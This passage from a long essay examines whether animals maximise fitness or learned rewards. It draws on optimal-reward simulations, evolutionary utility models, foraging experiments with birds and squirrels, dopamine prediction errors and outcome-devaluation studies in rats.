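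Singh and colleagues conclude that the reward for exploring is innate, like the reward for eating. The psychologist Clark Hull held instead that all motivation comes from bodily needs such as hunger, or from things an animal has learned to associate with meeting them. On his theory, exploring is rewarding because it has led to food before. But exploring stays rewarding even when food stops following, while a learned association would fade, and children explore so soon after birth that they have had little time to learn the association. An innate reward for exploring fits Sutton's suggestion that our rewards probably include coming to understand the world, and it counts against the idea that everything a squirrel does serves satiation.

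In their view, rewards for play differ from rewards for eating or sex only in degree. Sex is more directly connected to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it.

### When rewarding fitness would be enough

In the hungry-thirsty world, a learner with a fitness-based reward could in principle catch up. Q-learning eventually finds the best policy for any reward if the environment doesn't change, the learner can observe everything relevant, and it has enough time. Singh and colleagues accept that under these conditions a simple fitness-based reward would lead to a policy that maximises fitness.

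Even then, the learner would have lost fitness while it was learning, and F measures fitness over its whole life. A squirrel that needed ten attempts to learn how to survive the winter would die before it learned.

The longer paper has a third world, in which extra time does not help. A simulated bird lives on a 3 × 3 grid with three dead-end corridors. One corridor has a worm at its end, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird cannot see a worm until it is on the same square. It plans its route using a model learned from experience, but the model's predictions depend only on what the bird observes now, not on which corridors it has just checked. The model keeps predicting worms where the bird has found them before.

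When rewarded only for eating, the bird got stuck and ate an average of 1.09 worms in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward function combined a reward for eating with a bonus for actions the bird had not taken recently. Before weighting, the bonus was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. It was therefore 0 for an action the bird had just taken and 0.9 for one it last took ten steps earlier. The bonus had a weight of 0.989, compared with 0.147 for eating. With this reward function, the bird ate 408.7 worms, because the bonus kept it moving from corridor to corridor despite its faulty predictions.

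This differs from the small extra rewards that designers use in reward shaping. One well-known form of shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged, and its influence disappears as learning goes on. It can speed up a learner that is heading for the right policy anyway, but it would do nothing lasting for the bird. Given the bird's model of the world, its best policy for the eating reward is a bad one, so it needs a reward that permanently changes what it does.

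A real animal would also struggle to learn from a reward for reproduction, because births are rare and many things have to go right before one happens. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, notes that a simulated animal rewarded only for surviving offspring would be unlikely to stumble on the whole sequence of necessary behaviour by chance. Each birth also carries little information about any particular choice. Suppose a breeding attempt succeeds 50% of the time on a diet of acorns and 55% of the time on hazelnuts. Selection in a large population would strongly favour a taste for hazelnuts, but a single squirrel would need about 1,600 breeding attempts on each diet to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards (5% significance and 80% power).

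Abrantes and colleagues get round this by giving each simulated agent, at every step, a reward equal to the number of copies of its genes in the living population. An agent with two living relatives that each share half its genes gets 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. When an agent dies, it gets a final reward for the copies that will exist afterwards, which the program estimates from the prospects of its surviving relatives.

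The agents lived on a grid and could attack one another for food. Their behaviour went through four stages. They first learned to survive and to attack everyone they met. As they became better at finding food, they began to reproduce, and they killed many of their relatives because they now met them more often. They then learned to recognise and spare their kin. In the last stage, old and infertile agents let younger relatives eat them. Agents trained this way also sustained larger populations than agents produced by a leading evolutionary algorithm, and drove those agents to extinction when the two groups shared a world.

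Agents can therefore learn from a reward very close to inclusive fitness, but these agents didn't compute it themselves. The simulator counted every gene copy in the world and gave them the total at each step, which Abrantes and colleagues say is "only possible within a simulation". Even with this count available, they used a denser version of the reward for the run that produced the four stages. Their results therefore don't address Tooby and Cosmides's doubt that any creature could have "maximize your fitness" built into it as a goal.

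### Why economists think nature gives creatures preferences over means

In the theory of choice, economists describe people as maximising expected utility, which raises a similar question. If natural selection shaped utility, why do people care about so much besides descendants? The evolved quantity in these economic models is effectively a goal, because the agent uses it directly to compare its options, whereas in the work of Singh and colleagues it is a training signal.

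Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, consider an agent that can accept or refuse an option, such as some food. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if not, with probability q. It has only rough evidence about each. Success gives it a utility of 1, and eating gives it an extra utility y, whatever happens afterwards. If δ is the agent's estimate of p − q, it eats when

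y + δ > 0.

Selection favours agents that eat exactly when p − q is actually positive. An agent that used its evidence perfectly would do this with y = 0, because it would understand what eating does for it, and a liking for food could only distort its choices. Samuelson and Swinkels prove that y = 0 is best for such an agent and, except by coincidence, not for an agent that processes its evidence imperfectly.

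Suppose a squirrel has known only good years, so it underestimates the danger of famine. A hawk may be nearby, and the squirrel estimates that eating now would change its chance of surviving to breed by δ = −0.02, when the true figure is +0.01. Let y be the amount that its liking for food adds to this estimate when it decides whether to eat. With y = 0 it wrongly goes without, and with y = 0.03 it eats. But the same liking will also make it eat on some occasions when the hawk really is there and its estimate is right. The best value of y is therefore a compromise that depends on how the squirrel tends to be wrong when it is close to undecided, not simply on how much good food does. Similarly, courtship helps an animal reproduce, but an animal that likes sex and knows what leads to it needs no separate liking for courtship.

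Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution adjusts the squirrel's tastes instead of correcting its beliefs because tastes are much easier for mutation and selection to change. If some animals like carrots a little more than others, selection will favour whichever taste works out best, however complicated the reason. Building in knowledge of vitamin A and all its effects on the body would take a vastly more complicated search. They assume that an agent must interpret all its evidence by a single rule. They admit this is unrealistic, but argue that the rules in any brain will be coarse compared with the variety of situations the agent meets.

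Samuelson and Swinkels' main result explains why people are more tempted by what is within reach, as when cashews on the coffee table are harder to resist than cashews in the pantry. If people in the past could judge quite well whether a hunt was worthwhile but judged the risk of famine badly, their decisions not to hunt would have been more reliable than their decisions not to eat meat in front of them. A strong liking for meat would have made them eat the available meat, but it would also have sent them on too many dangerous hunts. It works better to combine a moderate liking for meat with discomfort at leaving available meat uneaten, because the discomfort arises only when the meat is there. The same discomfort makes a diner miserable in a restaurant, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that this kind of inner conflict would have been useful to our ancestors too, and so is not an evolutionary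 error or merely a mismatch between past and present conditions.

In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) considers creatures that choose repeatedly between gambles whose odds they do not know. If they value each outcome by the expected number of offspring it produces, a simple rule of thumb lets them adapt quickly to any odds without holding beliefs about probabilities. Robson also proves a converse, that any rule that does as well for all possible odds must behave as though it contained this utility function. As Samuelson and Swinkels explain his account, utility attaches to things like nutrients because descendants alone are too small a sample to learn from, which is the same problem as with the acorns and hazelnuts. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen (2003) objects that Robson's scenarios ignore relevant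 ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that including those ideas gives a somewhat different picture of human behaviour.

Robson later worked out another version with Luis Rayo. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, separate what the long history of selection has established, such as that fatty food is valuable, from what only the individual can observe, such as where the prey is today. They show that, under certain assumptions about how actions affect fitness, a utility function of the form

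utility = offspring + a bonus that depends on the action

leads the individual to the choice that would be best given both sorts of information. Such an individual would give up some of the offspring it expects in order to get more food. An observer who knew everything would see it maximising expected fitness, while the individual's own preferences traded fitness away.

In all these models, preferences over the means to reproduction compensate for information the creature lacks. A creature with full information would need only offspring in its utility function. People who have learned about nutrition and reproduction still care about the means because that knowledge is recent, and selection has had almost no time to act on it.

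### Simulations without a fitness score

In the experiments of Singh and colleagues, the programmers chose a fitness function, F, and searched for the reward function that maximised it. Nature has no such score, so Kanagawa and Doya (2024) left it out of their simulation in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*. Their agents move around a walled area, gain energy by eating and lose it by living and moving. An agent with more energy is less likely to die and more likely to have a child. The child inherits its parent's reward function, with random mutations, but none of its parent's learned behaviour.

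An agent's reward at each step is

r = (w₁ × food eaten) + (0.01 × w₂ × force of movement),

and only the weights w₁ and w₂ evolve. Both began close to zero. Kanagawa and Doya expected w₁ to become positive, as a pleasure in eating, and w₂ to become negative, as a kind of fatigue that saves energy. They ran the simulation five times, for 300 to 400 generations each.

The weight on food became positive in almost all agents and usually exceeded 4. The weight on movement became slightly negative in three runs, as expected, but strongly positive in the other two, so those agents found exertion itself rewarding. This wastes energy and can disrupt the behaviour of an agent that already knows how to forage. Kanagawa and Doya guess that the reward for exertion helps newborns, which have not yet eaten and would otherwise have no reason to move. They suggest that a reward function that changed between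 childhood and adulthood might solve the problem. Five runs are too few to tell whether selection favoured this reward or just failed to remove it.

The rewards that evolved depended on the environment. When food was plentiful, they showed hardly any pattern, probably because agents did well whatever they found rewarding. When the food was in one cluster that moved from corner to corner, the weight on movement was mostly negative in all five runs.

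Kanagawa and Doya also added a second type of food. When it contained only a little energy, its reward weight ranged from negative to positive, although eating it always helped. When it was poisonous and reduced the agent's energy, its weight still ended up positive in most runs. The agents survived because their weight on normal food was higher. Selection reliably set the most important reward but let the others vary, even to harmful values.

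An exhaustive search finds the best reward function on its list, so "optimal" describes its result. The word fits evolution less well, because a population of 130 to 150 agents keeps any reward function good enough to survive the competition, and some of what it keeps is useless or harmful.

Bailey's simulation also has no fitness score, but it allows faster change. Each creature inherits from its mother a set of reward weights and an expectation of how much reward each type of behaviour will bring. It revises both from experience and passes on the revised versions. The population gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmful, strengthened useful ones and responded appropriately to new objects in its world. A squirrel cannot revise its inherited rewards and pass on the changes, so we can learn little from the speed of Bailey's creatures about how quickly evolution would correct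 a harmful reward.

### Consequences for both arguments

Satinder Singh later co-wrote "Reward is enough", which describes the same arrangement in a footnote about internal rewards that serve a design goal. The paper's hypothesis is only that abilities arise in the service of some reward, so a gap between internal reward and fitness is not an objection to it.

The experiments by Singh and his co-authors give less support to the claim in "Reward is Enough" that the choice of reward matters little. A simulated bird rewarded only for eating found about one worm, and the same bird with a bonus for variety found about 400. Silver and colleagues could reply that their hypothesis is about behaviour that maximises reward, and that the first bird failed to maximise its own. But squirrels are limited learners too. Much of what they can do may depend on rewards that selection has adjusted over a very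 long time, and an artificial learner given a simple reward lacks that adjustment. Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning advises designers to use reward to specify what a robot should achieve, not how. In their longer paper, Singh and his co-authors still call this good advice for people who would have to guess which rewards work, but they acknowledge the role of search. Their best rewards contained a good deal of "how", and finding them took an extensive search.

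Selection on fitness repeatedly produced rewards for something else, which supports the premise of writers who draw a warning from evolution. In the hungry-thirsty and boxes worlds, the search still selected proxies even though it was exhaustive and the rules of the world did not change between generations. Human tastes therefore need not be a sign that evolution did a poor job or that the world changed too fast for it.

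When the world changes, a proxy reward may stop increasing fitness. The box-openers opened empty boxes for 10,000 steps, which prepared them well for the food that arrived later. If food had never arrived, the same reward would have kept them opening empty boxes for the rest of their lives. The optimal reward is the best on average over the environments in P, but its definition doesn't guarantee that it will increase fitness in an environment outside P.

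None of these simulations tests whether animals maximise their internal rewards, because the programmers built reward maximisation in when they chose the learning algorithm. For real squirrels and birds, the evidence has to come from watching them forage.

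## Whether foraging animals maximise a reward

Foraging is a convenient test of whether animals maximise anything, because biologists can count the mealworms a bird eats and time how long it takes to eat them. Researchers using optimal foraging theory choose a quantity in advance, usually the net energy an animal gains per unit of time, then work out how an animal that maximised it would behave and compare this prediction with what real animals do. The claim is only that animals behave as if they were maximising the quantity, but it is informative because the prediction can fail. The quantity is a proxy for both fitness and internal reward, on the assumption that animals which feed faster leave more descendants and that their nervous systems reward feeding.

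### When to leave a patch

A squirrel in a hazel bush picks the easy nuts first, so its rate of gain falls the longer it stays, but travelling to another bush takes time. According to the marginal value theorem, which the ecologist Eric Charnov published in 1976, a forager does best to leave when its current rate of gain falls to the best average rate it could get from the whole habitat, including travel time.

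Suppose a squirrel has collected 10t/(t + 4) nuts after t minutes in a bush. That gives it 5 nuts after four minutes, and it never quite reaches 10. If the next bush is τ minutes away, its long-run rate is

R = 10t / [(t + 4)(t + τ)].

R is highest when t² = 4τ, so the best stay is 2√τ. If the journey takes 4 minutes, the squirrel should stay for 4 minutes. It then gets 5 nuts every 8 minutes, or 0.625 a minute. When it leaves, its rate in the bush, 40/(t + 4)², is also 0.625 a minute. If the journey takes four times as long, 16 minutes, the squirrel should stay twice as long, 8 minutes.

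The squirrel could do this without calculus. It would need only a rough sense of how well it is doing now and how well it usually does, or a habit that happened to make it stay in each place for the right length of time.

Richard Cowie published a well-known test of the theorem in 1977. He kept six great tits in an aviary with artificial trees, which held pots of sawdust with pieces of mealworm hidden inside. He simulated longer travel between pots by fitting lids that were harder to remove. The birds then stayed longer at each pot, as the theorem predicts, and the prediction fitted better once he included the energy they spent on travelling and searching.

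Later tests gave the theorem less support. *State dependent behavior and the Marginal Value Theorem* (Nonacs, 2001) reviewed 26 studies that could show whether animals stayed too long or left too early. In 23 of them the animals did not leave at the predicted time, and in 19 of those they mostly stayed too long. The 19 include Cowie's great tits, which sometimes left too early but more often stayed too long. Bluegill fish overstayed by between 4% and 157% on average. Some animals came much closer to the prediction, including a group of starlings in which 11 out of 12 matched it. Seven further studies contradicted the theorem but showed no clear tendency to stay too long or leave too early. Tree sparrows, for instance, spent the same average time in patches of every quality.

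The theorem's broader predictions have been more accurate. Animals generally prefer rich patches to poor ones and stay longer in them. But their deviations from the predicted leaving times are not just random error, which would make them leave too early about as often as too late.

One reason for caution about this bias is that overstaying often reduces the rate of food intake only slightly. In the hazel example with a journey of 4 minutes, staying 2 minutes too long lowers the rate from 0.625 to 0.6, a loss of 4%, while leaving 2 minutes too early lowers it to 0.556, a loss of 11%. An animal that can't judge the time exactly therefore does better to leave late than early. Some modellers go further and propose that foragers try to secure enough food under the widest range of conditions, rather than the most food under the conditions they expect.

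Nonacs has a different explanation, which is that animals also respond to predators and to their own energy reserves. In his simulation, a predator may be hiding in a patch, so each step without an attack makes it less likely that one is there. The chance of being caught falls from 10% on the first step to about 4% by the sixth. A forager that leaves at that point has a 5% chance of dying on the way and then faces the 10% risk in a new patch, for a total risk of 14.5%. If it has good energy reserves, it should therefore stay even after food has become scarce. Simulated foragers that took account of their reserves and of predators consistently stayed longer than the marginal value theorem predicts.

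An experiment with blue jays fits this explanation. The birds stayed too long in empty patches, and feeding them beforehand made them stay even longer. A well-fed bird loses less by wasting time. Starlings collecting mealworms for their chicks were best described as maximising the energy available for the chicks' growth, not the parent's own satiation.

Repairing the theory like this is risky, because a biologist who can add predators, reserves and chicks after seeing the results can always find some quantity that fits. Nonacs partly avoids this problem because predation risk can be measured separately, and his model makes new predictions about it. The tests are also imperfect. In *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, Dunning (1988) found that nearly every assumption he examined had failed in at least some studies of birds, so a bird that doesn't behave as predicted may be in a situation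 the model does not describe.

### What to eat

A second standard problem in the theory is whether an animal should stop for poor food when better food may be on its way. Suppose a large piece of mealworm provides 8 units of energy and takes 4 seconds to eat, while a small piece provides 2 units and takes 2 seconds. Eating a small piece therefore brings in 1 unit a second. If a bird waits 12 seconds on average for each large piece, eating only large ones brings in 8/16 = 0.5 units a second, so it should eat the small ones too. If it waits only 2 seconds, eating only large ones brings in 8/6 = 1.33 units a second, so it should ignore the small ones. Surprisingly, the number of small pieces doesn't affect whether the bird should eat them.

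Krebs, Erichsen and colleagues (1977), in *Optimal prey selection in the great tit (Parus major)*, tested a model of optimal prey choice with five captive birds and a moving belt that carried large and small pieces of food past them. When both sizes were scarce, the birds took both. When large pieces became common, the birds became selective and favoured them, and they stayed selective when small pieces became common as well. The model also predicts that the change should be all or nothing, but the birds changed gradually and kept taking some small pieces that they should have ignored.

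In these two problems, energy per unit of time predicts which way behaviour will shift when conditions change, and often roughly how far. This is decent evidence that the animals behave as if they were maximising it, but it would be a mistake to treat the remaining errors as noise in the behaviour of a perfect maximiser.

### Pigeons that divide their time

Psychologists who study learning have found a different regularity. In 1961 Richard Herrnstein let pigeons peck at two keys that delivered food at unpredictable intervals. The share of pecks that a bird gave to each key roughly equalled the share of its food that came from that key. This is the matching law:

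B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = F₁ / (F₁ + F₂),

where B₁ and B₂ are the amounts of behaviour on the two keys and F₁ and F₂ are the amounts of food obtained from them.

On Herrnstein's keys, matching is also close to the best a pigeon can do. Food that becomes available on one key stays available until the bird pecks that key, so the bird gets more by checking both. Separating matching from maximising requires keys that work differently. Suppose key 1 delivers food at random while the pigeon is pecking it, at an average of 3 meals for every minute spent there. Key 2 makes one meal available per minute on average and holds it until the pigeon comes. Quick, regular checks will collect nearly everything from key 2, so the pigeon should spend almost all its time on key 1. If it spends 95% of its time there, it gets about 3.8 meals a minute. A pigeon that follows the matching law spends two-thirds of its time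 on key 1 and gets 3 meals a minute, 2 from key 1 and 1 from key 2.

Herrnstein and Gene Heyman tested pigeons on a pair of keys like this in 1979. The pigeons came close to matching, so they got less food than they could have.

Matching is stable because both keys give the pigeon the same average return. In the example, key 1 gives 2 meals for two-thirds of a minute and key 2 gives 1 meal for one-third of a minute, so each gives 3 meals per minute spent on it. A bird that always shifts towards the key with the better average return, a process Herrnstein called melioration, will stop shifting at that point. A maximiser would instead compare the effects of a small change in how it divides its time. One more minute on key 1 would earn 3 more meals, while one more minute on key 2 would earn almost nothing.

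Reward drives every step of melioration, but melioration still doesn't lead to the most reward. REINFORCE differs because its average update points towards higher expected reward. An animal can learn from reward throughout its life without even behaving as if it maximised the total. In *A Reward-driven Model of Darwinian Fitness*, Teichmann, Alonso and Broom warn that the success of learning from reward can easily mislead observers into believing that animals just optimise rewards.

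A forager that spent all its time at the richer source would never find out that the poorer one had improved. *Irrational choice and the value of information* (Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik, 2015) mentions this disadvantage of exclusive choice in an unstable environment. It gives the pigeons a reason to sample the poorer source sometimes, but not to spend a third of their time there when quick checks would do.

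### Birds that pay for useless information

The most striking failure to maximise food comes from an experiment on pigeons by the psychologist Thomas Zentall and his collaborators. The pigeon chooses between two options, then waits ten seconds for any food to arrive. The first option gives food 20% of the time, and a coloured light at the start of the wait shows whether food is coming. The second gives food 50% of the time, but its lights don't indicate the outcome. The pigeon can't use the information from the first option, because nothing it does after choosing will shorten the wait or change the outcome.

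By the twelfth session, eight hungry pigeons were choosing the 20% option on 97% of trials, and so giving up 60% of the food they could have had. When the experimenters made the lights uninformative but kept the odds the same, the birds chose the 20% option only 12% of the time, so they had not simply misjudged the odds.

Vasconcelos and colleagues found the same preference in six starlings, which chose the informative option 99.9% of the time. The experimenters then lowered that option's chance of giving food. At 10%, the starlings still chose it almost always, and so missed 80% of the available food. At 5%, they chose it about 75% of the time on average, but they varied so much that this was not reliably different from chance. They stopped choosing it when it never gave food. When they could choose between the lights themselves, they preferred the light that guaranteed food to an uninformative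 one, and an uninformative one to the light that ruled food out, so they clearly knew what the lights meant.

Other species do this too, though less strongly. *Paradoxical choice and the reinforcing value of information* reports that rats will give up at least 20% of their rewards for the informative option. *On the value of advanced information about delayed rewards* reports similar behaviour in rhesus macaques and human gamblers.

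Vasconcelos and colleagues think that the starlings are following a rule that works well in nature. A predator that sees its prey vanish down a hole does not stand and wait for ten seconds. It gives up and looks for something else, so early bad news saves time. If the birds value options as though they could act on the news, the informative option is better than it looks. Let p be the chance of food, t the length of a chase and s the time it takes to find prey. Leaving out the time spent eating, the two rates are

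uninformative: p / (s + t)
informative: p / (s + pt),

because the predator completes only the successful chases. If s is negligible and t is 10 seconds, the uninformative prey yields 0.5/10 = 0.05 meals a second and the informative prey yields 0.2/2 = 0.1, twice as much.

This reply depends heavily on s, the time it takes to find prey. If s is 10 seconds, the uninformative prey yields 0.5/20 = 0.025 per second and the informative prey only 0.2/12 = 0.017. With these probabilities, the informative prey is better only if the predator can find another target within about 3.3 seconds. Vasconcelos and colleagues assume that the bird ignores search time when it chooses, which is how they get the result that the informative option wins whatever its chance of food.

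There is a good reason why it might. Wild predators usually meet prey one at a time, as Krebs's great tits did at the belt. The search is already over when a prey animal appears, so the predator should rank it by expected gain per second of pursuit, without s. This ranking puts the informative prey first. The laboratory presents both options at once, which would rarely happen in the wild. Two results support this account. When only one option was available, the starlings started sooner on the one they later preferred. The strong preference for the less rewarding option also did not appear when the informative signal came only just before the outcome, when a predator would have no chase left to cut short.

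But there are rival explanations. Perhaps a light that guarantees food becomes rewarding in itself, while a light that rules food out does little to discourage the bird, so the bird chooses the option that might show it the rewarding light. Or perhaps birds and mammals have evolved a separate appetite for reducing uncertainty, something like curiosity. In *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) tried to decide between these two explanations. They tested eight goldfish, because fish learn by association much as birds do. Both options gave food half the time, so the fish lost no food by choosing the informative one. Over 30 days and more than 500 choices each, the fish developed no preference, although they had learned to tell the signals apart. This counts against the view that ordinary learning by association is enough to produce the effect, but it is one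 experiment on one distantly related species.

The starlings may still be maximising reward if information is an internal reward, as Sutton's view of our own rewards would allow. The experimenters would then have counted only part of the reward. A starling that prefers a 10% chance of a meal to a 50% chance gives up an average of 0.4 meals per choice, so on this account ten seconds' advance notice must be worth at least 0.4 meals to it. An experimenter could check whether the same notice is worth as much to the same bird when the bird has to get it another way, for instance by working harder.

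### What a squirrel is born with

Silver and colleagues credited the squirrel in their example with perception, knowledge of nuts, motor control, planning, memory and enough social intelligence to bluff. Under their main hypothesis, any of these abilities could be inborn. Their conjecture about learning, however, needs evidence that animals acquire such abilities from reward during their lives, and there is surprisingly little such evidence from squirrels.

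In the mid-twentieth century, the Austrian ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt reared European red squirrels on liquid food in bare cages, so they had never handled a nut or dug in soil. When he gave them nuts, they ate some, and once they were full they carried others around the cage. They scratched at the hard floor, usually in a corner, put the nut down, pushed it with their snouts and made covering movements with their forepaws, though the nut remained in full view. They could not have learned this sequence from earlier meals of buried nuts.

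Even without the experiment, one could have guessed that squirrels don't learn to bury nuts from the main reward, which is eating them in late winter. A young squirrel buries nuts in its first autumn, before it has had any late-winter meal that credit assignment could link to the digging.

Squirrels do, however, have to learn to open nuts efficiently. Eibl-Eibesfeldt's inexperienced squirrels gnawed and levered at nuts without being shown how, but they wasted effort by gnawing in unhelpful places. With practice they learned to cut a groove where the shell would split easily. The movements are inborn, but squirrels learn to use them skilfully, very plausibly because they are rewarded with the kernel. This is the squirrel behaviour that best fits the kind of learning Silver and colleagues have in mind.

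Behaviour that looks like foresight does not always require planning. In North America, acorns of the white oak group sprout soon after they fall and keep badly, while those of the red oak group stay dormant until spring. Grey squirrels tend to eat white oak acorns and bury red oak ones. Michael Steele and colleagues (2006) found that hand-reared squirrels with no experience of acorns already showed this tendency, so something in the acorn is enough to trigger burying.

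To test memory in squirrels, Lucia Jacobs and Emily Liman (1991), in *Grey squirrels remember the locations of buried nuts*, released eight hand-reared squirrels one at a time into an outdoor enclosure, where each buried ten hazelnuts. When the squirrels returned 2, 4 or 12 days later, they found more nuts at their own sites than at sites other squirrels had used, even though the two kinds of site were often close together. Squirrels can smell buried nuts, so their success at other squirrels' sites provides an estimate, which "Reward is enough" lacks, of how well an animal does without the ability in question, here memory.

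The squirrel must have learned the locations, since no squirrel is born knowing where it will bury a nut. But it did not learn them from reward in the ordinary sense. It had buried each nut once, which took effort and meant giving up a meal, and it had never been fed at that spot. A simple learner such as REINFORCE or Q-learning would need to dig at a site and find food before it became more likely to dig there. The squirrel inherits a brain that stores places, so it can record where it buried a nut when this brings no reward and use that memory to find food days later.

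The evidence is weakest for bluffing. Grey squirrels sometimes dig and cover a hole without leaving a nut in it. They also tend to turn their backs on other squirrels while burying food, and they space their stores more widely when others are around. Steele and colleagues reported in 2008 that squirrels covered more empty holes after people had stolen their nuts, which suggests that this is a response to theft and not just clumsiness or a change of mind about the site. The finding doesn't show that squirrels intend other animals to hold a false belief, because a rule such as "after a theft, make more covering movements" would produce the same behaviour. It also doesn't show whether squirrels learn to do this because it saves them food or are born with a tendency to react to thieves this way.

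Of the six abilities, only motor skill shows clear signs of improving through reward. Squirrels surely learn other things from reward, such as which trees are worth visiting. But storing food for the winter, the behaviour that made the squirrel such an appealing example, depends on movements and preferences that the animal did not have to learn.

### Three meanings of "rational"

In *Meanings of rationality* (2006), the behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik, a co-author of the starling and goldfish studies, distinguished three standards of rationality. An animal is biologically rational if its behaviour maximises fitness across the circumstances in which its species evolved. It is economically rational if its choices are consistent enough for an observer to describe them as maximising some quantity, whether fitness or anything else. It is rational in the sense used by psychologists and philosophers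 if its behaviour results from reasoning about what it believes and wants.

An animal can meet one of these standards and fail another. Eibl-Eibesfeldt's squirrels were biologically rational, because burying spare nuts works in a wood, but they were not reasoning about how to hide a nut, or they would have noticed that it was still lying on the floor. The starlings may also have been biologically rational, if their rule works when prey come one at a time. They were arguably economically rational too, since a consistent preference for information over food meets that standard. They failed only by the standard of getting the most food from the apparatus, which was unlike the environment in which starlings evolved.

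Gigerenzer, in *Peacemaking among Inconsistent Rationalities?*, credits Kacelnik and his co-authors with showing that economic consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for adaptive behaviour. Animals that keep sampling poorer options, to check whether those have improved, can appear to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The sampling may serve them well, even though such a cycle violates one of the axioms that Bowling and colleagues say preferences must satisfy for a reward function to express them. An animal that always preferred less food to more would be consistent but would starve.

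Some animal choices seem inconsistent only because the animal's state changed between them. A bird that prefers large, slow meals when it is full and small, quick ones when it is hungry is not being inconsistent. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* points out that an experimenter can describe the options to a person, but an animal has to learn about them by experience, and repeated experience of different options often changes the animal's state.

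Most foraging experiments test either the first standard, with food as a substitute for fitness, or the second. When a great tit leaves a pot at the right time, it behaves roughly as if it were maximising its rate of gain. It might be comparing expected returns, or simply leaving after a certain number of seconds without finding food. An animal's errors sometimes reveal more about how it decides than its successes do. Nonacs's review includes starlings that stayed longer in a patch if their *last* journey had been long, although under the theorem only the average journey should matter. Those birds were evidently relying on recent experience, a reasonable shortcut that can look like maximisation when journeys hardly vary.

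Neither result shows whether the bird wants food, wants the satisfaction of eating it, or follows a good routine without wanting anything. To find out, an experimenter has to change how much the animal values the food, or offer the reward without the food, and see whether the animal's behaviour changes.

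## Whether animals seek the reward signal or the things that trigger it

Experimenters have tested whether rats want food or the reward that food brings. In some experiments, they made a food disgusting and watched whether the rats still worked for it. In others, they gave rats a lever that stimulates the brain's reward pathways without delivering food. These experiments are the closest natural test of whether reward becomes a goal, because they involve learning within one lifetime.

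### Errors in prediction

Much of an animal's learning seems to depend on the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expected. This difference is the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

s is the animal's previous situation, s′ is the next one, and r is the reward received between them. V is the value function, the learned prediction of future reward, and γ is the discount factor. When the outcome is better than predicted, δ is positive and the animal raises V(s) by αδ, where α is the learning rate.

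Suppose a light comes on at random moments and a squirt of juice worth r = 1 follows it. Let α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. At first V(light) = 0, so when the juice arrives, δ = 1 + (0.9 × 0) − 0 = 1, and V(light) rises to 0.5. The next squirt gives δ = 0.5 and raises V(light) to 0.75. After many trials V(light) is close to 1 and the juice produces almost no error. The error now occurs when the light appears, because the animal can't predict the light, and δ = 0 + (0.9 × 1) − 0 = 0.9. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, δ = 0 + (0.9 × 0) − 1 = −1.

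In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that certain neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. Schultz had recorded from single midbrain cells that release the chemical dopamine. Before learning, the cells fired a burst when juice arrived. After learning, they fired when the cue appeared and hardly responded to the juice. When the expected juice didn't come, their firing dropped below its normal rate at about the time the juice was due. If the cells had signaled juice or pleasure, they would have responded to the juice every time.

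On this account, dopamine carries the prediction error δ, although people often call it "the reward". The monkey doesn't have to want δ or even represent it. The error changes the value estimate V, which influences what the monkey does next. A monkey that wanted prediction errors would lose interest in juice it could fully predict. Wanting the reward r would make more sense, but the equation doesn't require that either. Reward could train V in an animal that wants food and company rather than r, as in Turner's pizza example.

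### Food that makes a rat ill

When a hungry rat presses a lever and gets a sugar pellet, it may be pressing to get the pellet, or earlier pellets may simply have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the act of pressing. In 1981, C. D. Adams and Anthony Dickinson found a way to tell these explanations apart. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes their experiment. Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press for sucrose pellets, then let them eat some and injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. A comparison group had the pellets and the illness at separate times. Over several pairings, the first group came to eat fewer pellets. All the rats could then press the lever again, but it no longer produced anything.

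The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed the lever less. The lever produced no pellets in this test, so a nasty taste could not have punished them for pressing, and pressing had only ever led to food they liked. The rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. REINFORCE could not do this, because it would have left the tendency to press as strong as before until pressing itself had a bad result.

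These rats had little training. According to Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, they had earned 50 pellets for single presses and another 50 at an average of nine presses each. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500. The illness reduced pressing in the first group, but the second pressed as much as healthy rats did. When the lever began to deliver pellets again, every rat with the aversion pressed less, so the long-trained rats had learned to dislike the food but had not used that knowledge in the earlier test.

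Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. In a 1998 experiment that Nelson also describes, rats pressed two levers for pellets. A sugar solution then began to arrive for free, but pressing one of the levers delayed it. Rats that had earned 120 pellets on each lever learned not to press that one. Rats that had earned 360 on each kept pressing it, even though they got less sugar as a result. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they were trying to get food or reward.

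Long training does not always produce a habit. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found in 1985 that thoroughly trained rats still pressed less for a food that had made them ill, and in 1988 that they could be even more sensitive to the food's loss of value than rats with moderate training. Their rats had several actions and several foods, which may have kept them attending to the link between action and outcome. Habits also appear sooner when reward depends on how much time has passed than when it depends on how many presses the rat has made.

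A habit also doesn't erase what the rat knows. When Etienne Coutureau and Simon Killcross temporarily inactivated a small region of the frontal cortex in overtrained rats, the rats' pressing again depended on the food's current value. Rats with little training usually still press a bit for food they now dislike. *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, a set of lecture slides, quotes Dickinson's suggestion that this remaining pressing is habit, and concludes that habitual and goal-directed processes both contribute to the same action.

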